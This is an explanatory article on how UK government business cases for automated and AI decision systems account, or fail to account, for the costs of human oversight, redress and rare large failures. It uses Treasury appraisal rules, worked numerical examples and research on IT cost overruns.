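# Do government business cases for AI count the costs of oversight and failure?

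## How governments decide an automated system is worth its cost

Before a government buys or builds an automated system, officials usually write a business case, which sets out the proposal's costs, benefits and risks so that someone senior can decide whether to fund it. Many of these proposals are for automated decision systems, which are software that makes or shapes decisions about people. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives examples such as software that flags suspect claims, picks out tax and social security cases for further checks, or compares faces at passport gates. An automated decision system is high-stakes if its errors can cause people to lose income, liberty, health or legal rights, though laws on "high-risk" and "high-impact" AI define those categories in their own ways.

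A business case usually forecasts the saving from an automated system in the budget of the department that wants it. The costs of error come later and often fall on others, such as the tribunal that hears the appeals, a local council, an advice charity, or a claimant whose payments stop. A proposal can therefore win approval on its expected saving before anyone has estimated the cost of its mistakes. How often that happens depends a good deal on who produces the figures and who checks them.

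### From idea to contract

In the United Kingdom, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets the process for central government. Under its *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026), a team in the department that wants the system writes the case, and a named "senior responsible owner" is accountable for the case and then for delivering the project. The team must show that the need is real, that its chosen option gives the best value, that suppliers can provide it on workable terms, that the department can afford it, and that there is a plan for running it. For a sizeable project, the team does this in three rounds, and independent reviewers examine the work at set points called gates.

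| Step | Who produces the figures | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and strategic outline case (the need, and a long list of options) | Project team | Gate 1 reviewers, then the approver |
| Outline business case (detailed costs, preferred option, plan for the tender) | Project team, with finance and commercial staff | Gate 2 reviewers, then the approver |
| Tender | Suppliers, in their bids | Project team, which compares the offers |
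| Full business case and contract | Project team, using the bids | Gate 3 reviewers, then the approver |
| Pilot | Project team, often with the supplier | The department's audit and risk committee, if it asks |
| Rollout | Project team | Gate 4 reviewers, before the system goes live |
| Review | The department | Gate 5 reviewers, at intervals; sometimes the National Audit Office |

A department usually approves its own proposals, through a minister, an investment committee, or the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury reviews a minority of proposals. Its *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026) lists the triggers, which include a cost above the department's delegated limit, a potentially expensive precedent, and anything "novel, contentious" or likely to have repercussions elsewhere in the public sector. By default,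 the Treasury team that follows the department's spending then carries out a desk-based review, with advice from specialists such as the Government Digital Service.

When spending meets none of those triggers and so needs no Treasury approval, HM Treasury applies no central controls by specialism, except on advertising. Cheap software can affect a great many claimants, so a system that matters a lot to the public may cost too little to attract outside scrutiny. The "novel, contentious" trigger should catch some of these systems. HM Treasury makes the final decision on whether a proposal qualifies, but in practice a department has to raise it first.

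A project's size also affects what the public can see. Departments must publish business cases for projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio within four months of Treasury approval. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, the Treasury body that oversees the portfolio, has cut it from over 200 projects to 81, and a project now needs a whole-life cost above £1 billion to enter (*Government Major Projects Portfolio data April 2026*, 2026). A fraud-detection tool costing a few million pounds falls far below that threshold, so this rule doesn't require its business case to be published.

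Pilots have no fixed place in the sequence. A team may run one before the full business case, to get better figures, or after signing the contract. *Assessing the returns from investing in AI* (2025), an article by the consultancy Frontier Economics, favours a controlled trial before full rollout, since a department can easily give some staff access to the software and compare them with staff who don't have it. Such a trial also measures how well people did the job beforehand, which departments often don't know. The National Audit Office warns of pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls". A tool that goes live this way can miss the gate review that tests whether the organisation is ready for it.

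### The arithmetic of approval

Appraisers give less weight to money that arrives later. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two economists whom HM Treasury commissioned to review the practice, set out the standard formula: Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, write the present value of a sum due in year *t* as

present value = (expected benefits in year *t* − expected costs in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

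where *r* is the discount rate. Adding up the present values for every year gives the net present value. The rate stood at 3.5% until the autumn of 2026, when the Chancellor confirmed a cut to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported. The lower rate gives distant costs slightly more weight. A £1 million legal settlement ten years away now counts as £744,000 in today's money, against £709,000 before.

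Suppose a system costs £1 million to build and saves £500,000 of staff time in each of the next three years. Discounted at 3% a year, those savings are worth about £485,000, £471,000 and £458,000 today, a total of £1,414,000, so the net present value is £414,000. If it also costs £150,000 a year to have people check the system's output and deal with complaints, the net present value drops to roughly minus £10,000, and the system is no longer worth buying.

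Suppliers and ministers more often quote a return on investment, which is savings divided by cost, so a return of 14:1 means £14 saved for each £1 spent. In the example, the return is 1.5:1 without the checking and about 1.03:1 with it. The second figure still looks like a small profit because the simple ratio ignores when the money arrives. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising proposals, notes that a ratio can also change depending on whether officials enter an item as a cost or as a smaller benefit, while the net present value stays the same. HM Treasury also tells officials not to accept or reject proposals based on a threshold ratio.

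Whole-life cost is everything a system costs its owner from planning to retirement, including the cost of moving to another system when a contract ends. HM Treasury counts only the cost to the public sector when it decides which proposals need its approval, so whole-life cost excludes a claimant's losses. Those losses belong in the wider appraisal of value for money, where HM Treasury tells officials to include significant effects on households, charities and other public bodies. It adds that merely moving a cost from one public body to another is not good value.

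The manual treats social security payments as transfers, which move money between people without making society as a whole richer or poorer. If a system wrongly stops a payment of £400, the department's financial figures show £400 less spending. The value-for-money figures either leave the payment out or show a £400 gain to the government and a £400 loss to the claimant, which cancel out. So if a forecast counts every stopped payment as a saving, the forecast savings grow as the system makes more mistakes, at least until someone corrects the mistakes.

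As a remedy, the manual requires officials to show separately who gains and who loses, and allows them to give more weight to losses among poorer households. Under the formula in the February 2026 edition, £400 lost by a household on half the median income counts as nearly £1,000. The claimant's debts, stress and lost time are further costs, which the business case includes only if somebody estimates them.

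The first of two adjustments meant to make forecasts more realistic corrects for optimism bias, the tendency of project planners to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. HM Treasury requires officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates by percentages based on their organisation's own past errors or, if those are unavailable, on generic tables. Frontier Economics notes that earlier projects provide little evidence for making this adjustment for AI. The evidence that does exist suggests that benefit estimates should be lowered. In May 2026 the National Audit Office wrote that promised productivity gains had not yet produced substantial savings for whole organisations, in government or in business, partly because a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely add up to a usable block of time.

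The second adjustment is a risk allowance, money added to a cost estimate for events that might happen. The simplest version multiplies the cost of an event by its probability, so a 5% chance of a £20 million failure adds £1 million. Many cost estimates instead use a "P90" figure, the amount that only one project in ten should exceed. A failure with a 5% chance lies beyond that point, so a P90 estimate can leave it out. HM Treasury acknowledges that such figures often miss rare and extreme costs.

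A project's core costs include money spent on preventing errors, but its budget usually leaves out the allowance for the remaining risk because the government insures itself. A team that cuts back on checking therefore makes its own project look cheaper, and the added risk appears, if anywhere, in the department's reserves. A team that spends money on preventing a risk may reduce its optimism-bias adjustment to match, which partly offsets this incentive, but only if somebody has estimated what the failure would cost.

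### What the software does and how people check it

How much checking a system needs depends heavily on how it reaches its results. The simplest systems apply fixed rules written by people, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed the limit. The same facts always give the same answer, so a tester can work through sample cases by hand and a lawyer can compare each rule with the statute. Most of this work happens before launch and again whenever the law changes. It needs care because a mistaken rule affects everyone it covers.

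Data matching compares records held in different places, such as benefit claims and payroll returns, and flags the cases that disagree. Even when the matching logic is sound, the records may be wrong. An employer may file twice, two people may share a name and a birthday, or a database built for one purpose may mean something slightly different when officials use it for another. Someone has to trace a sample of matches back to the original documents and, in a high-stakes system, should also contact the person before any money stops. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-documented failures of an automated decision system, used data matching and a fixed averaging rule, with no machine learning.

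Machine learning software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new ones. Testers can't tell from the code whether the scores are any good. They need a set of cases whose right answers they already know, so that they can count the wrong flags, meaning eligible or innocent people whom the system marks as suspect. They need to count these separately for different groups, since a system may do well on average and badly for some; Frontier Economics gives the example of image recognition that works less well for certain ethnicities. They also need a random sample of the people the system did not flag, to learn what it misses. Testing has to continue after launch because claimants' circumstances and fraudsters' methods change.

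Generative AI, which writes text or computer code in response to a request, is even harder to test. A summary of a claimant's medical file has no single right version, a second attempt may read differently, and a false statement can look as fluent as a true one. The most reliable check is for a person to compare the summary with the file, which takes part of the time the tool was supposed to save. Departments can check a sample instead, but they then accept some errors in the rest. They also have to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the underlying model.

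Many systems combine several of these methods. For example, an agency may use a machine-learning score to choose whose records to match and a fixed rule to determine what happens after a mismatch.

### One benefit claim, three kinds of cost

Suppose a cleaner with two jobs claims a benefit that depends on her earnings. One employer has filed a month's wages twice, so a data-matching system that compares her claim with payroll records flags her for undeclared income.

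If an officer looks at the flag, spots the duplicate and closes the case, the department has paid for a few minutes of the officer's time. Oversight costs include that time and everything else the department spends on testing, monitoring, audit and human review of the system's output.

If nobody checks her case and her payments stop, she complains and then appeals. The department then pays for redress, which includes staff to handle the complaint and appeal, the corrected decision, the refund and perhaps compensation. Part of the refund is money the department already owed her, so withholding it was never a real saving. Meanwhile, she may have borrowed to pay the rent. If a tribunal hears the appeal, another department may have to pay for the hearing.

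Then suppose that the employer's payroll software filed twice for 20,000 people. The department has to suspend the system, reopen every case, and possibly pay for an inquiry, litigation and a settlement. These costs of a large breakdown are failure costs. They can exceed the total cost of correcting cases individually, because the department has to find everyone affected, including people who never complained.

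The HM Treasury manual similarly divides the costs of risk into the cost of preventing a problem, the cost of correcting it and the cost of its impact. Officials who follow it therefore already have a place to enter most of these costs, at least where the public sector pays them.

### Where the evidence comes from

A published business case records what officials expected and which costs they thought worth counting when they asked for the money, but it can't show whether they were right. Auditors are better placed to judge that, because they examine spending afterwards and can usually demand unpublished departmental papers. But they choose a limited number of subjects and can only add up costs that somebody recorded. Frontier Economics recommends comparing predicted effects with actual ones to find forecasting errors and improve the next appraisal. To do this, a department has to keep both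 sets of figures in a comparable form.

Inquiries explain in detail how a particular system went wrong, who knew, and what it cost to put right. Governments set them up after serious failures, so they are a poor guide to how often systems fail. Trials can compare results with and without a tool, or with and without a human check on it, but most end long before an appeal or a lawsuit would have reached a hearing.

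## Calculating the cost of oversight and failure

A business case can account for checking, correction and breakdown by subtracting each of them from the savings it forecasts:

net value = savings − purchase costs − running costs − oversight costs − redress costs − (probability of a large failure × cost of that failure)

Every term covers the same period, here a year, with the purchase price spread over the system's working life. Each is the difference from what would happen if the department kept its existing process, because staff who check claims by hand also cost money and make mistakes.

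Savings should include only money that the state did not owe. Running costs include hosting, licences and support. Monitoring can easily be left out because it can go under different headings. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which models when automating part of a job is better than automating all of it, counts monitoring and retraining as model maintenance, while the formula above counts monitoring as an oversight cost. An official who copies a supplier's headings should check that monitoring appears exactly once.

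Oversight costs continue even when the software works well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that temporarily loses its automated checker and falls back on its staff. The staff can take over only if practice or training has maintained their skills, and new skills take time to develop. A department that relies on this fallback has to pay for that practice or training even in years when nothing goes wrong.

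The failure term includes two probabilities that officials can estimate separately. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) multiply the probability that a system fails by the probability that the failure then does harm, and by the average size of the harm. A 2% yearly chance of a large failure could come from a 10% chance of a serious fault and a 20% chance that nobody stops it in time. If better monitoring halves the second figure, the yearly chance falls to 1% without any change to the software.

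### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system flags 20,000 benefit claims a year as overpaid. Of these flags, 12,000 are right and save £2,000 each, or £24 million. Buying and running the system costs £4 million a year, and monitoring it costs £1 million. Staff review every flag, at £40 per flag, and catch half of the 8,000 wrong ones. The 4,000 they miss cost the department £300 each to put right. The system also has a 2% chance each year of a failure costing £300 million, which averages £6 million a year.

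| Cost added | Amount | Total yearly cost | Net value | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and running | £4.0m | £4.0m | £20.0m | 6:1 |
| Human review | £0.8m | £4.8m | £19.2m | 5:1 |
| Monitoring | £1.0m | £5.8m | £18.2m | 4.1:1 |
| Redress for wrong flags | £1.2m | £7.0m | £17.0m | 3.4:1 |
| Expected cost of a large failure | £6.0m | £13.0m | £11.0m | 1.8:1 |

The system is still worth having at 1.8:1, but the first estimate included less than a third of its full cost. The gap is wider when the software is cheaper. With the same savings, a system costing £1.7 million would start at 14:1, the return that the UK tax authority forecast for its child benefit checks. Adding the same £3 million for oversight and redress would reduce that to about 5:1.

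Human review pays for itself here, since £0.8 million of checking avoids £1.2 million of redress. If the business case leaves out redress, however, scrapping the review appears to save £0.8 million, when it would cost the department a net £0.4 million. The reviewers' success rate has only a small effect on the return. If they caught a quarter of the wrong flags instead of half, the return before the failure term would fall from 3.4:1 to 3.2:1. Review is worth more if it also makes a large failure less likely, because each percentage point off the yearly probability is worth £3 million.

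That probability is also the least certain number in the example:

| Yearly chance of a £300m failure | Expected yearly cost | Net value | Return | Chance of at least one failure in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £1.5m | £15.5m | 2.8:1 | 5% |
| 1% | £3m | £14m | 2.4:1 | 10% |
| 2% | £6m | £11m | 1.8:1 | 18% |
| 5% | £15m | £2m | 1.1:1 | 40% |
| 10% | £30m | −£13m | 0.6:1 | 65% |

The system breaks even at about 5.7%. An official can still approve it with some confidence if the true figure could be 1% or 3%, but has no basis for claiming any net value if it could be 6%.

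### Comparing with the process it replaces

The example assumes that nobody checked these claims before. Suppose instead that staff already found 3,000 of the 12,000 overpayments by hand, at a cost of £1 million, and wrongly stopped 1,000 other payments, which cost £0.3 million to correct. The new system then adds only £18 million of recovered overpayments and saves the £1.3 million spent on the old process. Its net value falls from £11 million to £6.3 million, and its return falls to about 1.5:1.

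The comparison can also favour the software. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, subtracts the expected yearly loss with AI from the expected yearly loss under the present process, and counts any reduction as a benefit. In his example of a lender, automation removes errors made by tired or inconsistent analysts but adds the risks of biased scores and of a model that goes out of date as the economy changes. A business case is therefore unbalanced if it leaves out either the risks that AI adds or those it removes.

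Few departments know how often their staff get decisions wrong, but the American states that run food benefits measure it. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that programme officials in each state draw a random sample of households every month, and state auditors re-examine the files and interview those households again. In the 2024 fiscal year, a payment counted as an error if it was more than $56 too high or too low. A state considering new software can therefore compare the software's error rate with a measured human one.

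### Why software errors come in bulk

If clerks get 4% of decisions wrong and make their mistakes independently, a department that makes 20,000 decisions a year would expect 800 errors, and in most years the total would fall between about 745 and 855. If software making the same decisions has a 4% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, the expected number of errors is also 800, but the actual number is either zero or 20,000.

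Most systems fall somewhere in between. For *n* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong, the spread in the total number of errors depends on the correlation *ρ* between errors in any two cases:

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

If errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) is 28 errors. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 393. Software errors are correlated because every case passes through the same rule, data feed or scoring model. Clerks' errors can be correlated too, since they may all follow the same mistaken instruction, but an individual clerk can notice that a result looks absurd and depart from the instruction.

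Correlated errors can raise the average cost of failure because mistakes can cost more to correct when many happen at once. A department can handle 800 scattered mistakes with its ordinary appeals staff, but 20,000 at once may mean suspending the system, hiring extra caseworkers and fighting a group lawsuit. Once somebody notices a software fault, though, one repair stops it everywhere, and the department can identify everyone affected if it has kept good records. Scattered human errors are harder to trace.

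A similar worry applies to algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that if several banks use one model, a borrower rejected by one bank gains much less than she would expect from applying to another. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be rejected everywhere.

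Their dispute matters when, say, fifty councils buy the same product, but less for a national benefit, where only one department decides and claimants never had anywhere else to apply. A refused claimant can appeal, but that does little for her if the appeal officer relies on the same faulty data.

### Why averages hide rare losses

The £6 million in the worked example never appears in any year's accounts, because the loss is zero in most years and £300 million in a bad one. At a 2% yearly risk, a department has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. Five such departments, if their risks are independent, have a 36% chance of all doing so. Officials who estimate failure costs from recent experience will therefore often put them at zero.

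The best evidence on how large IT losses are distributed comes from data on cost overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies, and had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated. On average, however, projects cost 1.8 times the estimate, and 2.1 times in the public sector, because a minority had enormous overruns. According to the *Author's clarification* (2023), 1,870 of the 4,677 projects cost more than planned, and 495, or about one in nine, cost more than double.

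Among projects that cost more than double their estimate, the overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate that the probability density is proportional to the ratio of actual to estimated cost raised to the power −2.3. By that estimate, 41% of these projects cost more than four times their estimate, and 12% cost more than ten times. Overruns that large would almost never occur under the bell-shaped normal distribution that managers often assume. The largest ratio, 280, came from a small job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

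To explain the pattern, they simulated a system of 300 components, gave one component a cost overrun and let it spread to every component that depended on it. About half the components had no such links, while one had 75. Across 5,000 runs, the total costs also fitted a power law. The simulation shows that shared dependencies can produce extreme losses, but the researchers did not test whether this happened in the actual projects.

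*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares IT with 22 other kinds of project and concludes that only IT has a tail so heavy that neither its mean nor its variance is finite. In a newsletter summary of the article, Percival reports that about 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, and that some 18% overran by more than half, with an average overrun of 453% among those. The article puts the tail parameter at 0.92, and a value of 1 or below means that no finite average exists. In a 2022 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated 1.3 on the same scale for all projects that more than doubled in cost, but less than 1 for part of the extreme tail, and also concluded that no average overrun can be calculated. Actual losses are always finite, but an average from a small set of past projects will probably be too low, and one new disaster can change it completely.

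Earlier work on governments alone found a milder version of this. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun, but 18% were outliers that exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter.

These figures can't supply the 2% in the worked example. The 2022 data cover the cost of delivering a system and exclude maintenance and operations, so a benefits system that was delivered on budget and then wrongly cut off thousands of people would count as a success. The data also exclude cancelled projects and describe IT in general instead of AI. But they give officials a reason to expect that failure costs will also be small in most cases and huge in a few.

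### Who pays, and who loses

The £24 million in the example stays with the government instead of going to people who weren't entitled to it. That is a saving for the department but only a transfer for society. A minister may still want to recover the money because it was not owed, but the benefit is to fairness and the public finances. The reviewers' time is a resource cost to society, because those staff could have done other work.

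| Item | Department | Claimants | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments correctly stopped | Saving | Loss of money not owed to them | Transfer |
| Software, review, monitoring, complaints staff | Cost | No direct cost | Resource cost |
| Benefit wrongly withheld, later refunded | Saving, then an equal cost | Loss, then a refund | Transfer |
| Compensation | Cost | Payment that offsets a loss | Transfer |
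| Claimants' stress, illness and lost time | No cost unless it compensates them | Cost | Resource or welfare cost |
| Lawyers, inquiries, mass reassessment | Cost | Their own legal costs | Resource cost |

Officials can easily count refunds twice or omit them. The example's savings exclude money withheld because of wrong flags, so its £300 million cost of failure should also exclude refunds of that money. If the business case had counted the 4,000 wrongly stopped payments as savings, at £2,000 each, the forecast would have risen to £32 million, and the refunds would then belong among the costs.

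Suppose that £100 million of the £300 million is compensation and the other £200 million is spent on caseworkers, lawyers and an inquiry. The department's expected cost is £6 million a year, of which £4 million is for resources used up. If claimants also suffer £150 million of harm, two-thirds of it compensated, the expected cost to society includes that £4 million and another £3 million a year for the harm. The department's accounts cover the harm only through the compensation, so they leave out the remaining £50 million.

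### Why the costs go missing

One reason is that the costs of oversight and the savings from it can fall on separate budgets. US states decide who gets food benefits, but the federal government has historically paid for the benefits in full, so a state that paid for extra checks mostly saved federal money. Under a 2025 law, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs from October 2027, which could amount to hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in some states. Chohlas-Wood links the new charge to greater interest in pre-payment checks, but also reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme, which could move the cost onto the households they serve.

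Short horizons also remove failures from the figures. At a 2% yearly risk, the chance of a large failure during a five-year business case is 9.6%, just low enough for a P90 estimate to leave it out. Over ten years the chance is 18%, so the estimate has to include it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models which tasks people will hand over to AI. In its model, the cost of verifying work rises with the wait for results and with the price of experts' time. A wrong benefit decision may come to light only at a tribunal, long after the department has claimed the saving.

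Choosing a probability of failure is also difficult. A department that has never had a large failure has no rate of its own to use, and if it leaves the spreadsheet cell blank, the cost of failure is counted as zero. It could use a rate from similar systems elsewhere, but planners tend to see their own project as unique, which gives them little reason to look up how often similar projects failed. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uniqueness Bias* that seeing a project as unique leads to poor performance.

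Finally, the people who decide how much to check often don't bear the harm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a formula for the cost to a worker who hands a task to AI:

cost = *C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ(*s*) + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ*(*s*) × *C*_w

Here *C*ₐ is the cost of using the AI, *C*ᵥ(*s*) the cost of checking with effort *s*, *p*ₐ the probability that the AI is right, *φ*(*s*) the probability that the check catches an error, and *C*_w the cost of doing the task by hand. The last term grows as the worker catches more errors, because she has to redo the work each time. An error she misses adds nothing to this cost, though it lowers the quality of what her employer receives. A department is in a similar position if claimants bear the cost of the mistakes it doesn't find.

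### Which numbers in recent AI cost models are real

Recent models usually include the right headings, but most of the figures under them are assumptions. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error reactivated old code. The fault was in ordinary software, not machine learning. They assume that the firm could have lost $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm, then set the actual loss equal to the expected loss and work backwards to a 98% probability of failure. This step doesn't work, because a single loss can't show how likely it was. Their estimate that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million also assumes that oversight would have reduced the chance of harm to 15%. The formula is still useful for organising an estimate,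 but Srivastava and Sah leave testing it on data to future research.

Huwyler recommends a reserve of 10–15% of the AI operating budget for unexpected problems. He also puts yearly maintenance at 15–25% of the original development cost, citing a consultancy report on data quality. Both figures are rules of thumb. In the worked example, his reserve would be about £1 million at most, even if all £7 million of purchase, running, oversight and redress costs counted as operating budget. The expected failure cost is £6 million. The size of a budget is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do, particularly when the software is cheap. Huwyler acknowledges that probabilities are hard to set for new kinds of risk but argues, reasonably, that it is better to state a guess than to leave it hidden.

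Even a business case designed around failure can leave the largest loss out of its total. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) estimates what errors cost a telecoms company that handles 10 million customer-service transactions a year. The largest item in the yearly operating total is $14.6 million for correcting one type of violation, calculated from a theorem and an error rate taken from other research. The total excludes the cost of a data breach, which is listed separately at $15.6 million per incident. The paper labels its revenue figures as projections.

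*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book by an IBM engineer on organisations run partly by AI agents, sets a target of net savings of more than 2.5 times the total cost of ownership. Goujon labels his important claims as guaranteed by design, argued, targeted or measured, and states that none of the book's numbers are measured.

Chohlas-Wood uses more real data than any of these. His simulation starts from errors that auditors found in food-benefit cases and compares two ways for staff to look for them before payment. Staff can check the cases that a statistical model ranks as risky, or check specific problems flagged by a language model. Under his main assumptions, the first method alone costs about seven times as much as a combination of the two. But the flags are simulated. He assumes that the AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80%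 of its flags would be right, and that a reviewer would need five minutes per flag and correct 80% of the real errors. An hour of checking would then fix between seven and eight errors. For the risk-ranked cases, he assumes that checking each part of a file would take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. The combination remained cheaper under a wide range of other assumptions, but he describes AI's effectiveness at finding these errors as largely unproven.

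## What official guidance and published business cases count

Four official documents are relevant to how British officials estimate the cost of an AI system. HM Treasury's appraisal manual covers public spending of every kind. The Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) explains how to choose, buy and run AI. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) gives formulas for the benefits of digital projects, and its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) helps teams list what could go wrong. Only HM Treasury's manual tells officials to weigh all three kinds of cost against the savings, though it puts them under broader headings.

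| Guidance | Oversight costs | Redress costs | Failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury's manual | Required, where the spending prevents a risk | Expected, as the cost of correcting a problem | Expected, including liabilities that depend on a future event |
| Government Digital Service's AI Playbook | Work required, but no price requested in the business-case pages | Channels for complaint required, but no price requested there | Fallback plans advised, but no price requested there |
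| UK government's benefits framework | Outside its scope | A formula for the change in reprocessing costs; appeals left out of the cost per transaction | Only as a benefit, when a project avoids losses from cyber attacks |
| UK government's risk toolkit | A question about the cost of fixing and maintaining the system | A category of risk, scored from 1 to 25 | Questions about costly errors and fines, with risks scored from 1 to 25 |

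### What HM Treasury tells officials to price

HM Treasury requires officials to count some costs but only advises them to count others. They "must" include spending on prevention in a proposal's core costs and "must" allow for the maintenance needed to sustain its benefits. They "should" include the costs that arise when something goes wrong. A reviewer whose job is to catch wrong flags prevents a risk, so leaving her pay out of a business case breaks a rule, while leaving out compensation only goes against advice.

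The manual's example of these costs is a system outage, which is usually obvious within minutes, whereas a wrong benefit decision may stay hidden until the claimant appeals. HM Treasury also lists litigation as a risk and tells officials to include contingent liabilities, costs that arise only if a certain event happens, such as a charge for ending a contract early. A hurried official would not be reminded by these examples to include the cost of appeals or refunds.

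The manual's most useful technique for rare failures is probably the switching value, which is the value an assumption would have to reach before an option stopped being worth the money. HM Treasury expects officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. The 5.7% break-even point in the worked example is one. Officials who don't know the true probability of a failure can still calculate the break-even point if they have an estimate of what the failure would cost. They can then ask engineers and lawyers whether the real probability could be that high.

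Optimism bias adjustments are less help, because a percentage increase on a cost the business case left out is still zero. An adjustment to the total could cover redress indirectly, but only if the department had recorded redress as a cost of its earlier projects.

HM Treasury also lets officials describe a cost in words when the evidence is too weak to support a number. This is reasonable, since an invented figure for distress may be worse than none. But a cost described in words doesn't reduce the net present value, so a proposal can report a high net present value alongside a paragraph about harm to claimants. HM Treasury tells decision-makers to weigh both, but how much weight the paragraph gets depends on who reads it.

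The effort that goes into a business case should match the proposal's "scale, cost, complexity and risk". If a high-stakes tool is cheap, a team in a hurry can use the low cost to justify a brief appraisal, even though the risk warrants a thorough one.

### Guidance written for AI and digital projects

The Government Digital Service, which sets standards for government technology, tells departments to have people validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. It also tells them to test a product fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards, and let users report problems and prompt a human review. It advises against using AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. A department that follows this advice will always have oversight costs for a high-stakes system.

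However, the Playbook's pages on business cases include no request to cost that work. They describe the business case as a chance to assess the return on investment and refer readers to HM Treasury's manual. The advice on drafting requirements for suppliers does mention hidden costs and continuing support, but a department may already have set its budget by that stage.

The Government Digital Service says an investment approaching £10 million typically needs a full business case under the Treasury rules. For smaller investments, it strongly recommends considering lighter guidance designed for agile projects, which teams build and revise in short stages. Departments must still put new digital spending above £100,000, and new technology spending above £1 million, through their own assurance boards. A £3 million fraud-detection tool would therefore get an internal review, but its team might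 not have to write a full business case.

The benefits framework comes closest to a formula for redress:

saving = (wrong decisions before automation − wrong decisions after) × average cost of reprocessing each one

The UK government warns in the framework that automation may increase wrong decisions, making the saving negative. In the earlier comparison, staff wrongly stopped 1,000 payments a year and the new system wrongly stopped 4,000. Each error cost £300 to put right, so the formula gives a loss of £900,000. A second version of the formula replaces the reprocessing cost with the average effect of an error on the person concerned, which would count some of the harm to claimants. Both versions need a figure for wrong decisions after automation, which before launch can come only from a pilot or a similar system elsewhere.

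The framework's method for moving services online gives a different result. In its example, 20,000 of a service's 100,000 transactions move from phone and post to the web. A phone transaction costs £4, a postal one £8 and an online one 25p, so the department saves £115,000. The government tells teams to exclude the costs of appeals and of the transformation itself from these unit costs, so that all services calculate them in the same way. If a wrong decision again costs £300 to correct, 384 extra mistakes, or fewer than two for every hundred transactions moved, would wipe out the saving.

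The advice on testing assumptions has a similar gap. Teams are advised to model best, middle and worst cases by varying how many people use the service and how much time the technology saves, for example 15% instead of 30%. The worst case is then a smaller saving, and a loss would appear only if the team also varied the number of wrong decisions or the cost of correcting them.

The framework covers only benefits and is meant to be used alongside HM Treasury's manual. A team that uses both gets ready-made formulas for many kinds of saving but has to work out most of the costs of error itself. The UK government's *Performance review of digital spend* promised further guidance to help departments submit better-evidenced proposals. It also promised to collect data on the results of projects funded in 2025 for use in the 2027 spending decisions. If departments include corrections and complaints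 in that data, they can use it to estimate the cost of redress in later bids.

### Scores in place of sums

The government's risk toolkit, published in September 2026, names more costs than the other AI guidance. Its questions cover the cost of scaling up a system after a pilot, errors that are expensive to fix, the extra staff and money needed for maintenance, and fines. It also treats people's ability to challenge a result and obtain redress as a separate category of risk.

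Teams then score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiply the two. A chance below 5% scores 1 for likelihood, and a chance above 80% scores 5. The £300 million failure in the worked example therefore gets the same score whether its yearly chance is 0.5% or 4.9%, although the system's net value is £15.5 million in the first case and £2.3 million in the second. With the top impact score, the failure's total is 5, while a minor problem that is almost certain to happen, with an impact of 2, totals 10.

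The result also depends on the period over which likelihood is measured, which the scale does not specify. A failure with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance over ten years, which moves it up a level and doubles its score.

Broad bands make sense for sorting a long list of risks, especially since, as the government acknowledges, AI projects have little history from which to estimate probabilities. But a risk score of 5 can't be subtracted from a saving of £24 million. Unless someone converts the highest-scoring risks into pounds, they stay in the risk register, and the return on investment is calculated from the business case alone.

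### What published savings estimates leave out

Governments rarely publish full business cases for AI systems, so most published figures come from headline estimates and success stories. The benefits framework includes several British examples. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), an article from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, discusses two American examples.

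| Estimate | Given a money value | Mentioned without a price | Missing from the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the UK civil service, £6.3bn a year | Staff time and salaries | A possible rise in wrong decisions | Software, checking, large failures |
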